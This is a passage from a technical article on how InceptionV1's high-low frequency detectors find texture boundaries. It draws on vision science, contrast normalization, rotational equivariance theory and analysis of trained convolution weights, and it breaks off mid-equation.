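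The remaining step is to compare places. A 3×3 weight grid with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right can do this, and conv2d2 is the first layer after the merging that has such grids. In general, merging doesn't have to come first. A network could compare left with right separately for each member of a Gabor pair and then add the results, and in the example it would still get 4 + 2 = 6. InceptionV1's architecture favours merging first because conv2d1 comes before any layer that can compare neighbouring positions.

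### Evidence from human and animal vision

Graham notes that perception experiments, rather than recordings from neurons, were the main reason for proposing these models. DiMattina and Baker (2019), in *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, learned the second filter from people's answers. They showed people textures with higher contrast on a randomly chosen side of a diagonal boundary and asked which way the boundary tilted.

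DiMattina and Baker's model starts with a fixed bank of fine Gabor filters that measure local contrast in each orientation, much as complex Gabor units do. Two coarse filters, one for each answer, combine these measurements. They found the shape of the coarse filters by adjusting the weights until the model predicted the observers' choices.

The learned weights formed a step, with a roughly constant value on one side of the boundary and the opposite sign on the other, which is the comparison in the numerical example. Training the model on the correct answers instead produced a similar step, so the observers were using the image much as an ideal observer would. DiMattina and Baker also simulated observers who looked at only part of the image. The fitting procedure recovered those layouts, which shows that it doesn't produce a full step regardless of the data.

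The layout of the weights depended on the task. When observers judged whether a nearly vertical boundary leaned slightly left or right, the weights were concentrated near the boundary. The exact angle is visible only close to the boundary, although whole regions are useful for deciding roughly where it runs.

In another experiment, DiMattina and Baker used a texture whose elements had two orientations. They compared a model in which each coarse filter combines both orientations with one that keeps them separate until later. The model that combined them at the earliest possible stage fit the data better. This is consistent with a unit that takes input from several kinds of texture detector and compares their activity across one boundary.

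These results support a step-shaped comparison within a filter-rectify-filter model, but DiMattina and Baker assumed that general architecture from the start. The model predicted how often observers were right much better than it predicted the evidence behind each answer. On individual trials, its internal evidence correlated only modestly with the observers', at about 0.25 on average.

Recordings from animals are harder to interpret. *Cortical processing of second-order motion* tested neurons in area 18 of the visual cortex with a fine pattern whose contrast varied slowly across the image. A conventional linear neuron should not respond to this pattern. Some of the neurons have fine-scale inputs with a preferred orientation, which has no fixed relation to the neuron's preferred boundary orientation. We'd expect this if one stage measures the texture and another measures its layout.

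*Orientation-Cue Invariant Population Responses to Contrast-Modulated and Phase-Reversed Contour Stimuli* disputes that such responses require a second filter. In its recordings from V1 and V2, the first two areas of the macaque visual cortex, a model with only small oriented receptive fields predicted all the orientation-selective population responses. One reason this can happen is that varying the contrast of a wave adds new waves to the image:

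$$
(1+m\cos\omega_m t)\cos\omega_c t=\cos\omega_c t+\tfrac{m}{2}\cos(\omega_c+\omega_m)t+\tfrac{m}{2}\cos(\omega_c-\omega_m)t.
$$

Here $t$ is position, $\omega_c$ is the frequency of the fine wave, and $\omega_m$ and $m$ are the frequency and strength of the contrast variation. A fine filter tuned to one of the two added frequencies responds to the variation without comparing regions. A response to a second-order pattern is therefore weak evidence for a second stage unless the experiment rules out a response from such a filter.

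Hallum and Movshon (2014), in *Surround suppression supports second-order feature encoding by macaque V1 and V2 neurons*, offer a different explanation for the same selectivity. They recorded from 61 neurons in V1 and 74 in V2 while presenting each neuron's preferred fine grating with contrast that varied across the image. Most neurons preferred a particular orientation of the contrast variation. Hallum and Movshon attributed this preference to the layout of the region that excites the neuron and the surrounding region that suppresses it. If the suppressive region lies mainly to one side, texture on that side reduces the response. An elongated excitatory region can also create an orientation preference, but without distinguishing the two sides. This explanation depends on the placement of the two regions and doesn't require a separate population of texture-boundary neurons.

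The benefit of a second stage can be small in natural images, where boundaries have many cues. *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues* trained classifiers to tell object edges from shadow edges. A bank of Gabor filters reached 78.5% and 70.8% accuracy on new images from two image sets. A filter-rectify-filter model, which fed the rectified outputs into six additional units, reached only 80.3% and 73.8%.

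### Contrast normalization

Contrast normalization divides a unit's response by the combined activity of a group of units. Graham gives a simple form:

$$
R_1=\frac{s_1c_1}{\sigma+w_1c_1+\sum_{j=2}^{N}w_jc_j}.
$$

$c_j$ is the contrast that stimulates unit $j$, $s_1$ is the first unit's sensitivity, and the weights $w_j$ set how much each unit contributes to the division. The constant $\sigma$ is positive and prevents division by zero. Normalization may serve partly to keep responses within a limited range while preserving each unit's preferences for orientation and frequency.

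In some tasks, a single linear filter can explain how well people perform if its output is normalized. *Segmenting surface boundaries using luminance cues* used discs covered in black and white dots, with more white dots on one half and more black dots on the other. Adding equal numbers of black and white dots to both halves left the difference in average brightness unchanged but made people worse at finding the boundary. A linear filter that measures only the brightness difference can't explain this decline unless its output is normalized by dividing it by a measure of contrast, which the added dots increase.

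Normalization didn't fully fix the single-filter model when the experimenters added a faint step in brightness across the disc, because a single filter would respond to both the step and the dots. The experimenters told nine observers to ignore the step. When it ran at right angles to the dot boundary, the observers were correct 82% of the time, the same as without it. A filter-rectify-filter model fitted the data well because its small first filters respond much more to dots than to uniform areas.

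In these images one half is brighter, so the linear filter produces a useful signal for normalization to divide. The numerical example has no such signal. Dividing 2 and −2 by a positive number changes their size but not their signs, so normalization after the linear filters still can't identify the side.

Normalization can detect texture contrast if the units in the denominator lie on one side. A unit could divide the rectified texture $A$ on the left by 1 plus the rectified texture $B$ on the right. With the values from the example, texture on the left gives 6/(1 + 0) = 6, texture on both sides gives 6/(1 + 6), or about 0.86, and texture on the right gives 0. This is an alternative to subtraction, but it still requires rectified inputs from different places.

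AlexNet's normalization divides each response by the activity of a few other channels at the same position, so it can't give the network's blur-contrast boundary units their preference for one side. That preference must come from another operation.

### Texture selectivity without learned spatial filters

Several studies have tested how far untrained filters can go. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020), in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*, compared AlexNet with recordings from macaque V1 and V2. The images came from 15 texture families. Each texture had a matching noise image with the same mix of spatial frequencies but without the texture's more complex statistics. The comparison used a modulation index,

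$$
M=\frac{r_{\text{texture}}-r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{texture}}+r_{\text{noise}}},
$$

where $r$ is a response. The index is 0 if a unit responds equally to both kinds of image, and positive if it prefers texture.

V1 neurons had an average index of about 0 and V2 neurons about 0.12. AlexNet showed a similar change, from −0.04 in its first layer to 0.18 in its second. The second layer's index fell to 0.05 when its own weights were random, and to 0.01 when the weights in both layers were random.

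Laskar and colleagues then searched each layer for 103 units whose average index best matched that of 103 V2 neurons across the texture families. The table gives the remaining error in this match for one of their selection methods.

| Network output | Error |
|---|---:|
| First layer | 0.63 |
| Second layer, after the ReLU | 0.33 |
| Second layer, after pooling | 0.22 |
| Second layer, after normalization | 0.22 |
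| Second layer, in a network retrained without normalization | 0.30 |
| Second layer, with random weights in both layers | 0.52 |

Most of the improvement appeared after the ReLU, and pooling added to it. The size of the ReLU's effect is hard to interpret because responses before the ReLU can be negative, so the denominator of the index can be close to zero and the index can become very large. Part of the improvement may come from the ReLU making the index meaningful.

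Laskar and colleagues tested the role of spatial structure more directly by shuffling the trained weights in both layers across positions within each filter. This kept the values but destroyed their arrangement, and the match to V2 was only slightly better than with random weights. The arrangement of the weights therefore matters for this kind of texture sensitivity. Because both layers were shuffled at once, the test doesn't show which layer's arrangement matters more.

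Receptive field size also mattered. In VGG16, another image classifier, receptive fields grow more slowly, and the largest improvement came in the third layer instead of the second. The third layer's receptive fields are 44 pixels wide, compared with 16 in the second. A texture detector may need a receptive field large enough to measure a texture's statistics.

Each image contained a single texture or its matching noise, so none of these results concerns a boundary. The texture and the noise had the same spatial frequencies, so a perfect detector of high spatial frequency could have an index of 0. The comparison with V2 is evidence about how networks recognize a texture, but not about how they determine which side of a boundary it is on.

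Random filters did better at describing textures. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) used the responses of shallow, untrained networks as the descriptions. Patches of the same texture consistently had more similar descriptions than patches of different textures. New textures generated from these descriptions sometimes looked as good as those from the best trained models, though they varied less.

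This is consistent with the poor match to V2, because a description that combines many random filters can distinguish textures even if few of the filters individually respond more strongly to natural texture than to noise. Even without training, a random filter has spatial structure, since it covers several pixels and gives them different weights.

Later layers can use that structure. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022), the first layer of VGG networks stayed at its random starting values while the other layers were trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small labelled photographs. This hardly changed the performance of deep networks, apparently because the later layers learned different weights to compensate.

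Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze all the spatial filters in a range of networks. The loss of accuracy was smaller in networks with a learned 1×1 convolution after each spatial one. Let $f_k$ be the frozen filters and $\alpha_k$ the learned weights of the 1×1 layer. If no nonlinearity comes between them, then

$$
\sum_k\alpha_k(f_k*x)=\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kf_k\Bigr)*x,
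$$

where $*$ denotes convolution. Mixing the outputs of fixed filters has the same effect as using a new filter made from them.

For example, suppose the network has two arbitrary filters with weights (2, 1) and (1, 1). Neither takes the difference between neighbours, but twice the first minus three times the second gives (1, −1), which subtracts one neighbour from the other. In the same way, nine independent 3×3 grids can be combined into any 3×3 grid, including one that subtracts the right side from the left. A layer with 64 input channels needs 9 × 64 = 576 independent filters to produce every possible filter this way. This helps explain why the method works especially well in wide networks, which have many channels.

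The choice of fixed filters still matters when there are few of them. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) used only 16 hand-picked filters throughout a network and trained the weights that combine their outputs. Edge filters performed better than random ones. A small set of suitable filters can apparently replace some of the variety of a large random set.

These studies show that a network can learn which spatial pattern to use without changing any weights in its spatial filters, but not that it can do without spatial patterns. The equation also doesn't hold if there is a ReLU between the two layers, as there is between conv2d0 and conv2d1.

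### Where position has to enter

Detecting a change of texture requires position in the weights at two scales. The first filter has to weight neighbouring pixels differently to distinguish fine texture from coarse. A later step then has to distinguish one side of the patch from the other. Rectifying the responses and combining channels at the same location don't require position in the weights.

The second requirement applies only to units with a polarity. A unit can detect that texture is uneven without encoding where the texture is. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex* includes such a step, which measures how much contrast varies within a region. In the example, the rectified values (2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) have a mean of 1 and a variance of 6/7, while uniform texture has a variance of 0. Reversing or scrambling the list leaves the variance unchanged, so this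 measure can't distinguish texture on the left from texture on the right, or a clean boundary from scattered patches. The paper reports that this step was stronger in human V2 and V3 than in V1.

Suppose the first stage measures texture at the centre of each small patch and doesn't distinguish left from right. The filters can then detect polarity, meaning which side the texture is on, only if at least one later weight grid treats the two sides differently. If every later grid stayed the same when we swapped its left and right columns, reflecting the image would reflect all the response maps. The unit at the centre would give the same output as before, so it couldn't prefer texture on the left to texture on the right.

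One way around this is to put the asymmetry into the first filters. One filter could measure texture at the left end of its patch and another at the right end, and a 1×1 layer could subtract one rectified response from the other. The comparison would then need no spatial grid of its own, but the weights of the first filters would still contain position. In InceptionV1 this approach could work only at a very small scale, because the filters in conv2d0 are 7 pixels wide, which leaves about three pixels for each side, while a high-low frequency detector in the 3×3 branch of mixed3a covers a patch 43 pixels wide.

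Conv2d2 can make a wider comparison. The left column of its 3×3 grid depends on pixels 1 to 11 of a 19-pixel patch and the right column on pixels 9 to 19, so they overlap by only three pixels. Mixed3a can compare still wider regions. If conv2d2 has already found the contrast and has separate channels for the two polarities, mixed3a can pass the result on using a single weight at the centre of each grid. If conv2d2 supplies only the amount of texture at each place, mixed3a's grids need weights of opposite sign on the two sides.

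## What does each account predict about the weights?

InceptionV1 could compare texture across a boundary in conv2d2, in mixed3a or in both, so the architecture alone doesn't show how a high-low frequency detector gets its preferred side. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* sets out two hypotheses.

On the invariant-to-equivariant account, conv2d2 channels measure how much fine or coarse texture is present, with no preferred side. The detector's preference comes from how its own weights on those channels vary across positions. On the equivariant-to-equivariant account, some conv2d2 units already respond to fine texture on one particular side, and the mixed3a detector gets its preference from them. In the extreme version, the detector copies one earlier unit. In a more moderate version, it combines several small contrast units into a larger one, much as InceptionV1's early curve detectors feed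 its later ones.

The two accounts predict different patterns in the weights, so we can tell them apart by examining the weights. Tuning curves can't distinguish them, because either account can produce a family of detectors that covers the full circle. According to the article, there may also be other possibilities.

### One equation for both accounts

Let $R_g$ turn a response map or weight grid by a rotation $g$. For a detector $o$, let $go$ be the detector whose preferred direction is that of $o$ turned by $g$. Similarly, let $gc$ be the turned version of input channel $c$. If $c$ has no preferred direction, then $gc=c$.

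Ignoring the bias and the ReLU, which act the same way at every position, a detector's total is

$$
z_o=\sum_c K_{o,c}\star x_c,
$$

where $\star$ means sliding the grid over the map and summing the products. Turning the grid and the map together turns the result, so

$$
R_g z_o=\sum_c (R_gK_{o,c})\star(R_gx_c).
$$

Now turn the image. Channel $gc$ produces the map $R_gx_c$, and the total of detector $go$ is the sum of $K_{go,gc}\star(R_gx_c)$. For this to equal $R_gz_o$, it is enough that

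$$
K_{go,gc}=R_gK_{o,c}.
$$

If we turn the detector and the input channel by the same angle, the weight grid between them turns by that angle too. Olah and colleagues state this rule more compactly, saying that two pairs of units with the same relative relationship have the same weights.

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) uses the equivalent rule for mirror images and distinguishes two cases that correspond to the accounts. In a lifting convolution, mirroring the image leaves each input channel in place but swaps each output unit with a partner. In a regular group convolution, the input channels swap with partners as well.

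### The step pattern

On the invariant-to-equivariant account, $gc=c$ and the equation becomes

$$
K_{go,c}=R_gK_{o,c}.
$$

The same input channels feed every detector, and only their grids turn. For a channel that responds to fine texture, the grids of a fine-left detector and a fine-top detector might be

$$
K_{\text{left}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
K_{\text{top}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-2&-1\end{pmatrix}.
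$$

The second grid is the first rotated 90 degrees clockwise. Each grid is a step, with positive weights on one side of the boundary and negative weights on the other. A channel that responds to coarse texture should have the same grids with the signs reversed.

The equation alone doesn't require a step, since a grid with nine equal weights also satisfies it. The weights need opposite signs so that the detector can distinguish one side from the other. For uniform texture to leave the total unchanged, they must also add up to zero.

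### The stripe pattern

On the equivariant-to-equivariant account, the input channels themselves have preferred directions. Suppose conv2d2 has a unit that responds where fine texture on the left meets smooth surface on the right. When such a boundary runs vertically through the middle of a detector's field, the unit responds at the centre and directly above and below it. A detector for fine texture on the left can add up these responses with positive weights along the boundary. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes the expected pattern as a solid positive stripe down the middle.

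The corresponding grid for a fine-top detector is a horizontal stripe, but it belongs to a different input channel, one that prefers fine texture at the top:

$$
K_{\text{left},\,\text{left}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&2&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
K_{\text{top},\,\text{top}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&2&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The first label names the detector and the second names the input channel. If the detector only copies the earlier unit, the stripe shrinks to a single positive weight at the centre.

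A trained stripe would probably be less sharp. The image patches behind neighbouring columns overlap, so a boundary through the middle column also lies within the patches of the columns beside it, and the contrast unit may respond there too. The weights could then be positive in all three columns and largest in the middle. Unlike a step, this pattern doesn't have opposite signs on the two sides.

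The sign and size of the weights should also depend on the channel's orientation relative to the detector's. A fine-right contrast unit responds to the reverse of the pattern a fine-left detector prefers, so its stripe should be negative. A fine-top contrast unit ideally doesn't respond to a vertical boundary, so it can't provide evidence for one. Its weights should be small, or negative if the detector uses it to rule out horizontal boundaries.

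### Comparison circuits

Olah and colleagues found both types of circuit in the trained network InceptionV1. In one color-contrast circuit, a group of channels for color and a group for black and white feed units that prefer color on one side and black and white on the other. Both groups are mostly invariant to rotation. The weights have the same arrangement in each unit but are rotated from one unit to the next, as the invariant-to-equivariant account predicts for texture.

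The curve circuit has the other pattern, a stripe of weights whose sign depends on relative orientation. Olah and colleagues compared four early curve detectors, a quarter turn apart, with four later ones. Along the curve's tangent, each later detector has positive weights from the early detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the one with the opposite orientation. The tangent corresponds to the boundary in texture contrast. Olah and colleagues chose these units for their clean weights, so a typical circuit may be messier.

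In the line circuit, color-contrast units feed line detectors. A vertical line detector has positive weights from units that respond to a color difference across a vertical boundary, regardless of which color is on which side. It has negative weights from units that respond to a color difference across a horizontal boundary. In the curve circuit, weights for opposite orientations have opposite signs.

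The symmetry equation only requires pairs with the same relative orientation to have matching weights. It doesn't determine the sign of those weights, which depends on what the later unit detects, so the two circuits can differ. A line detector can respond regardless of polarity but a high-low frequency detector can't, so the curve circuit is the better guide to what an equivariant-to-equivariant texture circuit would look like.

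InceptionV1 may contain such a circuit in a later layer. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah et al., 2020) lists four larger-scale high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a. These could build on the smaller detectors in mixed3a, but the article doesn't examine how the network computes them.

### Comparing one channel across all detectors

A single trained grid may not clearly show a step or a stripe, even though the two are easy to tell apart in an ideal drawing. Comparing one input channel's grids across detectors of every orientation is a stronger test.

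On the invariant-to-equivariant account, these grids are turned copies of one another. If we turn each grid back by its detector's preferred angle, they should all match. On the equivariant-to-equivariant account, fixing the channel changes its orientation relative to each detector. Rearranging the symmetry equation gives

$$
R_g^{-1}K_{go,c}=K_{o,\,g^{-1}c}.
$$

After turning the grids back, we are comparing how one detector weights several channels with different orientations. Those grids should differ.

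| Detector | Grid from a plain fine-texture channel | Grid from a fine-left contrast channel |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-left | Positive left, negative right | Positive vertical stripe |
| Fine-top | Positive top, negative bottom | Small or negative weights |
| Fine-right | Positive right, negative left | Negative vertical stripe |
| Fine-bottom | Positive bottom, negative top | Small or negative weights |

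A sign reversal between opposite detectors doesn't by itself show which account is right. Turning a step by 180 degrees reverses every sign in its grid, so both columns of the table contain such reversals. But turning a vertical stripe by 180 degrees leaves it unchanged, so turning the grid can't explain a stripe that is positive for one detector and negative for its opposite.

Two quantities make the comparison more exact. One is the total weight $S$. The other is a vector $m$, with its first component pointing right and its second pointing up, that gives the direction in which the weights become more positive:

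$$
S=\sum_{a,b}K(a,b),\qquad
m=\sum_{a,b}K(a,b)\,(b,-a).
$$

For the example steps, $S=0$ and $m$ is a vector of length 8 that points to the fine side. For the same-orientation stripes, $S=4$ and $m=0$, and for a stripe from the opposite orientation, $S=-4$. The invariant-to-equivariant account predicts that $S$ stays the same from one detector to the next while $m$ turns with the detector. The equivariant-to-equivariant account predicts that $S$ changes with relative orientation.

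These quantities also help with detectors that aren't a quarter turn apart. A 3×3 grid can be rotated exactly only by multiples of 90 degrees. Moving each of the eight outer weights one place around the centre approximates a 45-degree rotation. A direction such as $m$ can turn by any angle, although the coarse grid will still introduce some error.

The pattern of the weights is more informative than their overall size. Bökman and Kahl explain that a layer with ReLUs can preserve a symmetry by exchanging units and multiplying their responses by positive numbers. Two detectors may therefore be rotated copies of each other even if one responds twice as strongly to everything, so researchers should scale their weights to the same overall size before comparing them.

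Running the test doesn't require deciding in advance whether the channel has an orientation, but interpreting a failure does, because a failure could mean either that the channel has an orientation or that the detectors are poor copies. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) introduces a way to group features into families automatically and measure how each one changes under a set of transformations. Its InceptionV1 results are for mixed3b, so the same analysis would have to be done on conv2d2 to help here.

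### Oriented channels in an orientation-free group

A channel can pass the test even if it has a preferred orientation. Suppose conv2d2 has one channel for fine vertical stripes, $v$, and another for fine horizontal stripes, $h$. If a detector uses the same grid for both, then

$$
K_o\star x_v+K_o\star x_h=K_o\star(x_v+x_h).
$$

Rotating the image by 90 degrees swaps the two channels and rotates their maps. Their sum acts like a single channel that responds to fine stripes in either direction. Although neither channel is invariant to this rotation, a set of detectors can place the sum on different sides, as the invariant-to-equivariant account describes.

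In this case, each channel passes the test on its own. The grid of weights from $v$ rotates from one detector to the next, while $v$ still responds to vertical stripes. This is evidence that the detectors do not depend on the channel's orientation, but not that the channel lacks one.

Some channels are invariant only to certain rotations. Olah and colleagues note that hatch texture detectors look the same after a quarter turn. A comparison limited to quarter turns would classify such a channel as invariant, even though a 45-degree turn might show a difference.

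The group also has to be reasonably complete. If conv2d2 had only the vertical channel, the detectors would find the correct side for vertically striped cloth but miss the same cloth turned 90 degrees. Combining many channels into one weighted group can hide such gaps, so it is worth testing individual channels as well as groups.

### Both routes at once

A detector can also use both kinds of evidence. Consider a fine-left contrast channel that responds somewhat to fine texture anywhere in its patch. A fine-left detector could weight it with a step because it indicates fine texture, and add a stripe because it indicates the right contrast. The fine-right detector would use the reversed step and a negative stripe:

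$$
K_{\text{left}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1\\2&2&-2\\1&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
K_{\text{right}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&1\\-2&-2&2\\-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Either grid could be mistaken for a slightly uneven step. The vector $m$ points left in the first and right in the second, as the invariant-to-equivariant account predicts. But $S$ is 4 in the first and −4 in the second, and rotation can't explain that change because it leaves a grid's total the same. The difference in $S$ comes from the stripe.

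Different channels can also use different routes, with most contributing steps and a few contributing stripes. Asking how much each route contributes may therefore be more useful than asking which one the network uses. The weights alone only partly answer this, because a channel with large weights has little effect if it rarely responds.

### Must the earlier layer be equivariant?

Both sets of predictions assume that rotating an image rotates each channel's map in conv2d2 and may also reorder the channels. If this assumption were false, the detectors could still form a neat family even though their weights fitted neither account.

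A network can be equivariant even if its layers are not. Bökman and Kahl give a small example with two inputs and one hidden unit. The hidden unit depends only on the first input, and the output is always zero, whatever the hidden unit's value. Swapping the inputs therefore never changes the output, but it can change the hidden unit's value, and there is no other hidden unit to compensate. Setting the hidden unit's weights to zero makes the layers equivariant without changing the output.

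Bökman and Kahl also describe a more realistic exception. If an important feature appears in several orientations in every image, a network needs to detect it in only one orientation. Woven cloth, for example, has threads in two perpendicular directions. A unit that detects only vertical threads would respond to the cloth before and after a quarter turn, even if the layer had no unit for horizontal threads.

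#### The identifiability theorem

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) proves that if a network's weights are identifiable, equivariance of the whole network implies equivariance of each layer. Weights are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only by symmetries of the hidden layers, such as a reordering of the units. The theorem allows for inactive or duplicate units, as long as the weights are identifiable in a smaller network without them.

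The argument is short for a convolutional network and image rotations. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output for image $x$ with weights $\theta$, and let $g^{-1}\theta$ be the weights after turning every filter backwards by $g$. Using turned filters on the original image is equivalent to using the original filters on a turned image and then turning the result back. If the network is equivariant, this gives

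$$
f(x;g^{-1}\theta)=g^{-1}f(gx;\theta)=f(x;\theta).
$$

Turning all the filters therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. If the weights are identifiable, the turned filters must be the original filters in a different order, apart from any rescaling that the nonlinearity allows. So the layer already contains a turned copy of each filter, as in the symmetry equation.

InceptionV1 doesn't clearly satisfy the assumptions. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for fully connected networks with certain nonlinearities, including the hyperbolic tangent, but for deep ReLU networks it remains an open problem. One obstacle is the identity

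$$
\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=x.
$$

Two units with opposite weights can together pass a signal through the ReLU unchanged, so networks with quite different weights can compute the same function.

Shahverdi and colleagues saw a related effect in small networks trained on CIFAR10 with a penalty for treating mirrored images inconsistently. When the activation function was the hyperbolic tangent, most first-layer filters were symmetric or had mirrored copies, some with reversed signs. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, a network trained to reproduce its input had many pairs of filters that were negatives of each other. Shahverdi and colleagues attribute these pairs to the same way of bypassing the nonlinearity. InceptionV1's first layer also has many opposite pairs, but its complex Gabor units add the members of a pair instead of subtracting them.

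The theorem also assumes exact equivariance. Since a high-low frequency detector distinguishes all four sides, exact equivariance to quarter turns would require the detectors to come in sets of four. Mixed3a has fifteen, so at least one rotated copy is missing.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would be compatible with both accounts. It guarantees that rotating the image has an orderly effect on each hidden layer, but doesn't determine what that effect is. The rotation could leave every channel in place or exchange each channel for its rotated copy.

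#### Measurements in trained networks

Trained networks seem to use a mixture of the two. To measure how closely a network follows the symmetry equation for mirror images, Bökman and Kahl mirrored all its filters, reordered the channels to match the original as well as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If the network follows the equation closely, averaging should hardly reduce its accuracy. The table gives their results for VGG11, an image classifier, on CIFAR10. The output difference is the average change in output when the image is mirrored, relative to the output's size.

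| Training | Output difference | Relative loss of accuracy after averaging |
|---|---:|---:|
| No mirrored images | 0.410 | 5.0% |
| Mirrored images included | 0.282 | 4.0% |
| Mirrored images and a penalty for different outputs | 0.063 | 0.2% |
| Symmetry built into every layer | Almost 0 | 0.1% |

The networks with the most consistent outputs also had the most symmetric layers. This supports the idea that equivariant networks usually have equivariant layers, even among ReLU networks that the theorem doesn't cover. Bökman and Kahl also observed that networks without built-in symmetry seem to have some channels that are symmetric on their own and others that come in mirrored pairs.

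The same approach worked on ResNet50, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet. Averaging a standard network with its mirrored copy reduced accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the training method. In an earlier study, averaging two separately trained copies of ResNet50 reduced it by 20 points. Bökman and Kahl studied only left-right mirroring. Objects in photographs appear mirrored much more often than they appear rotated by a quarter turn, so the results may not carry over to rotation.

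Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, tested how channels respond to quarter turns of the image. For each channel, they searched the same layer for the channel whose turned map best matched the first channel's response to a turned image. They also measured how well each channel's own turned map matched that response. In the early and middle layers of a small convolutional network, matches with other channels were much better, so the network had learned turned copies more often than invariant channels. The early layers of larger ImageNet networks showed a similar difference.

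The comparison somewhat favours turned copies because the search includes the channel itself, so the first score can never be lower than the second. A layer with many channels also offers more chances for an accidental match. *SEIS* (2026) used a different measure on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and found a similar pattern. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34.

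If these results also hold for conv2d2, many of its channels are probably oriented. That would make the simplest form of the invariant-to-equivariant account unlikely, because it requires every input channel to be invariant. The version in which oriented channels form an orientation-free group would still be possible.

Bruintjes and colleagues also found that the rotation equivariance of a network's final output doesn't reliably predict that of its intermediate layers. Of the six ImageNet models they tested, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 (a later relative of InceptionV1) had the most equivariance in their intermediate layers but the least in their final output.

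Some departures from equivariance may not come from the weights. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) traced much of the equivariance error in convolutional networks to downsampling and nonlinearities. These operations can cause aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sampling grid appears as a false coarse pattern. This could be a particular problem for a unit that compares fine texture with coarse. Its responses to rotated images might violate the symmetry equation even if its weights follow it exactly.

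The result also depends on the measure. Gruver and colleagues assumed that turning the image only turns each hidden map, which misses symmetries that also exchange channels. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) avoid this assumption by testing whether the responses to the original and turned images determine each other. They applied one version of the test to a Sobel filter, a step like the ones above, using all 65,536 possible 4×4 black-and-white images. A score of 1 means the two sets of responses determine each other completely. The filter scored 1 for a half turn, which only reverses the sign of its output, but 0.195 for a quarter turn, because the layer had no copy of the filter turned by 90 degrees.

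A perfect score is necessary for equivariance but not sufficient. It also doesn't distinguish channels that stayed the same from channels that swapped places, so a high score for conv2d2 would fit both accounts.

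## What do the trained weights show?

Most of the strong weights into the high-low frequency detectors form the step pattern. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* starts with one unit, mixed3a 110. Most of its conv2d2 inputs raise its response on one side of the grid and lower it on the other. The same input channels do this for detectors that face other directions.

### One detector and its inputs

Mixed3a has four parallel branches, and a unit's branch determines how many spatial positions have separate weights. Szegedy and colleagues list 64 units in the 1×1 branch, 128 in the 3×3 branch, 32 in the 5×5 branch and 32 in a branch that pools before a 1×1 convolution. The network joins the outputs in that order, so units 64 to 191 should belong to the 3×3 branch. The article discusses the weights of mixed3a 70, 110, 112 and 136, which are all in this range.

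All four detectors are in the 3×3 branch, so their grids have nine positions. If conv2d2 already supplied a finished contrast, a unit in the 1×1 branch could copy it. The lack of detectors in the 1×1 branch is only weak evidence that conv2d2 doesn't supply one, because the 3×3 branch contains half of the layer's units, and four units picked at random would all be in it about one time in sixteen.

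The grids that researchers read are expanded weights. Let $U_{k,c}$ be the weight from conv2d2 channel $c$ to bottleneck channel $k$, and let $V_{o,k}(a,b)$ be the 3×3 grid from that bottleneck channel to detector $o$. The expanded weight is

$$
K_{o,c}(a,b)=\sum_{k=1}^{96}V_{o,k}(a,b)\,U_{k,c}.
$$

According to *Visualizing Weights*, researchers usually compute it as a gradient. They replace each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one, or leave it out, and measure how much the detector's total changes when the channel's response at one position changes.

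For mixed3a 110, the article displays the grids from six conv2d2 channels. Some are positive on the left and negative on the right, and the others are the reverse. The columns also have the 1-2-1 pattern of a Sobel filter, which is the product of two simpler operations:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

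The row takes a difference across the boundary, and the column averages along it, giving the middle position the most weight. The article briefly mentions the resemblance but doesn't explain it. One possible reason is that a slightly tilted boundary puts part of a corner cell on the wrong side but leaves the middle cells mostly on the correct side.

### The same channels in every detector

The channels sort into the same two clusters for every high-low frequency detector. This is stronger evidence than a step in a single detector, which could have many causes. The article illustrates the pattern with mixed3a detectors 110, 112 and 136 and conv2d2 channels 89, 90, 98, 102, 119, 123, 163 and 188. One cluster responds to generally fine textures and the other to generally coarse ones. Channels within a cluster have similar grids. The clusters keep the same members from one detector to the next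 while the grids rotate, as the invariant-to-equivariant account predicts.

The clusters cover only the strongest weights. Each detector has 192 input channels from conv2d2, and the eight displayed are about 4% of them. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that networks tend to have a long tail of small weights, and that nobody knows how much of the computation depends on those small weights.

### Factorizing the weights

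To check that the clusters are real, the researchers used one-sided non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of weights with a few shared patterns. They applied it to six detectors. Arrange the expanded weights in a matrix with one row for each combination of detector and position, and one column for each conv2d2 channel. With nine positions per detector, the matrix has 54 rows and 192 columns. A factorization with two factors approximates each entry as

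$$
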